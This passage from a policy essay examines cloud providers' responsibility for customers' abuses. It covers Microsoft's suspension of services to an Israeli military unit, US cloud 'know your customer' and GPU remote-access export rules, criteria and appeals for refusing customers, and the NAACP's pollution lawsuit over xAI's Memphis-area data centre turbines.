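After the Guardian report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September that the reviewers had worked from the company's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not open the ministry's files. The records supported parts of the Guardian report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith announced that Microsoft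 had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

The two reviews suggest that lack of access to the files was not Microsoft's main problem. The unit had reportedly used Azure for this purpose since 2022, so Microsoft's records probably held some of the evidence in May, but the reviewers had no precise allegation to test. Some staff may also have known more than they told headquarters. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior managers worried about this and that the inquiry examined conflicting loyalties among employees in Tel Aviv. Smith said the Guardian's outside sources had provided information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. A provider can therefore do a good deal without reading customers' content if it takes outside complaints seriously and checks them against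 its own records.

Employees had been pressing the company for months. They protested at its headquarters, and some staged a sit-in in Smith's office. The New Arab reports that a dozen lost their jobs or faced arrest. Their group, No Azure for Apartheid, told The Verge that most of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remained in place. In July 2026, a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned and told colleagues that they had "the power and the responsibility", according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). This is the collective action Young had in mind, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the Guardian report and investor pressure.

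The decision probably did little to stop the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the report, weeks before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Israeli officials said the military had lost no operational capability. Microsoft could stop contributing to the harm, which is the least that the UN principles require, but one provider could not end it alone.

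Refusal can also create problems for other people. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* describes reports in October 2026 that the restrictions were complicating an American prosecution. The defendant, accused of joining the attacks of 7 October 2023, is challenging six recordings that prosecutors want to use as evidence.

In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), Microsoft announced closer checks before national security contracts. It had set up an anonymous channel for employees' concerns the previous autumn. The second review's findings had not changed. The summary did not mention that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business was leaving. Microsoft had promised to share the factual findings with the public, but on 7 December, Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) still called for a full report.

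That same day, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits. They relied on a whistleblower's records, which Amnesty International had examined. According to the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna (2026), Microsoft promised to answer regulators' questions but said that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor customers' workloads. A regulator could help here because it can demand information that a provider has promised not to look for.

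### Rules on knowing the customer

Banks have long had to check who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for cloud companies. The law firm Blank Rome explains that providers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted some foreigners' access.

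The duty to report depended on knowledge. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that this included awareness that something was highly probable, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. A provider therefore could not have counted on avoiding the duty by choosing not to look. But the rule never took effect, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it only as a proposal.

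A narrower rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by remotely using American chips in data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

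The threshold equals roughly 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

Data centres will now have a strong reason to find out who owns their largest customers. But the rule depends on where a customer is based, so a Chinese company that wanted to rent 1,000 H100s for medical research would trigger it, while an American company that rented 10,000 for abusive surveillance would not. The rule shows that governments can make the industry identify large customers, but it does little for the people those customers harm.

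### Who decides which customers to refuse

Microsoft's decision showed that a private company can cut off services to a state's security programme. Berger worries about this power, whose limits are unclear. If Microsoft objects to surveillance on Azure, perhaps it should also object when the same agency uses Word or Excel. A duty to refuse customers would make companies use this power more often, which might harm customers with unpopular but lawful causes. A newspaper or charity might struggle to find the computing it needed if the largest providers all refused it.

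Still, Berger wants companies to refuse seriously abusive programmes, because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. A provider that keeps serving a customer after credible reports of abuse has also made a decision, and it is no more accountable for that decision than for a refusal. The objection is therefore a reason to control how providers make either decision.

Berger recommends published criteria, which would help. Criteria based on how much a service adds to the harm could resolve the question about Word. Few organisations own the computing power needed to store a population's phone calls, but an agency can write its reports with almost any software.

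Customers also need a way to appeal. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services properly, but Microsoft had made the decision and also judged the reply. An independent reviewer would be fairer. When the alleged harm is less urgent, the appeal should come before the suspension, and the customer should have time to move its data, because cutting off a hospital's cloud services, for example, can harm its patients.

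Public rules would take most of the discretion away from companies. They are clearly better for the hiring tool, because a legislature can decide how employers may screen applicants, so a cloud company doesn't need to enforce its own view of fairness. Public rules are less dependable when the customer is a state, because governments rarely order a company to stop helping their own armies or their allies'. In those cases, a provider's refusal may be one of the few checks available, which makes the published criteria and the independent appeal more important.

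### Harm to the neighbours

A data centre can also harm people who live near it, whatever its customers do with the computers. Here the operator is responsible for its own conduct, which ordinary law can often deal with.

The best-known dispute concerns the data centres of xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, around Memphis, Tennessee. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI under the Clean Air Act over a power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reports the allegation that xAI unlawfully installed and ran dozens of gas turbines there to power its Colossus 2 data centre. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the site's alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year.

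The federal government has tried to end the case. In October 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the Justice Department could join the lawsuit but could not dismiss it on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it did have that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

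On 30 October, Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. The lawsuit can go forward, but she has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

This case avoids most of the obstacles that the rejected applicants face. The NAACP can point to specific turbines and to a law that requires permits, and it does not have to show that the turbines made any particular neighbour ill. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls such lawsuits a backstop for when regulators fail to act. The lawsuits can lead to penalties and an order to stop, but not to damages for the neighbours. A resident who wanted compensation for asthma would have to bring a separate claim and distinguish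 the turbines' effect from that of traffic and other industry.

Some of the harms data centres cause their neighbours are lawful. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council notes that 100 megawatts, a common threshold for calling a data centre "hyperscale", could supply about 80,000 American households. If a utility builds new power plants to meet such demand and spreads the cost over everyone's bills, residents pay more. To avoid this, they would have to persuade utility regulators to charge the data centre for the extra capacity.
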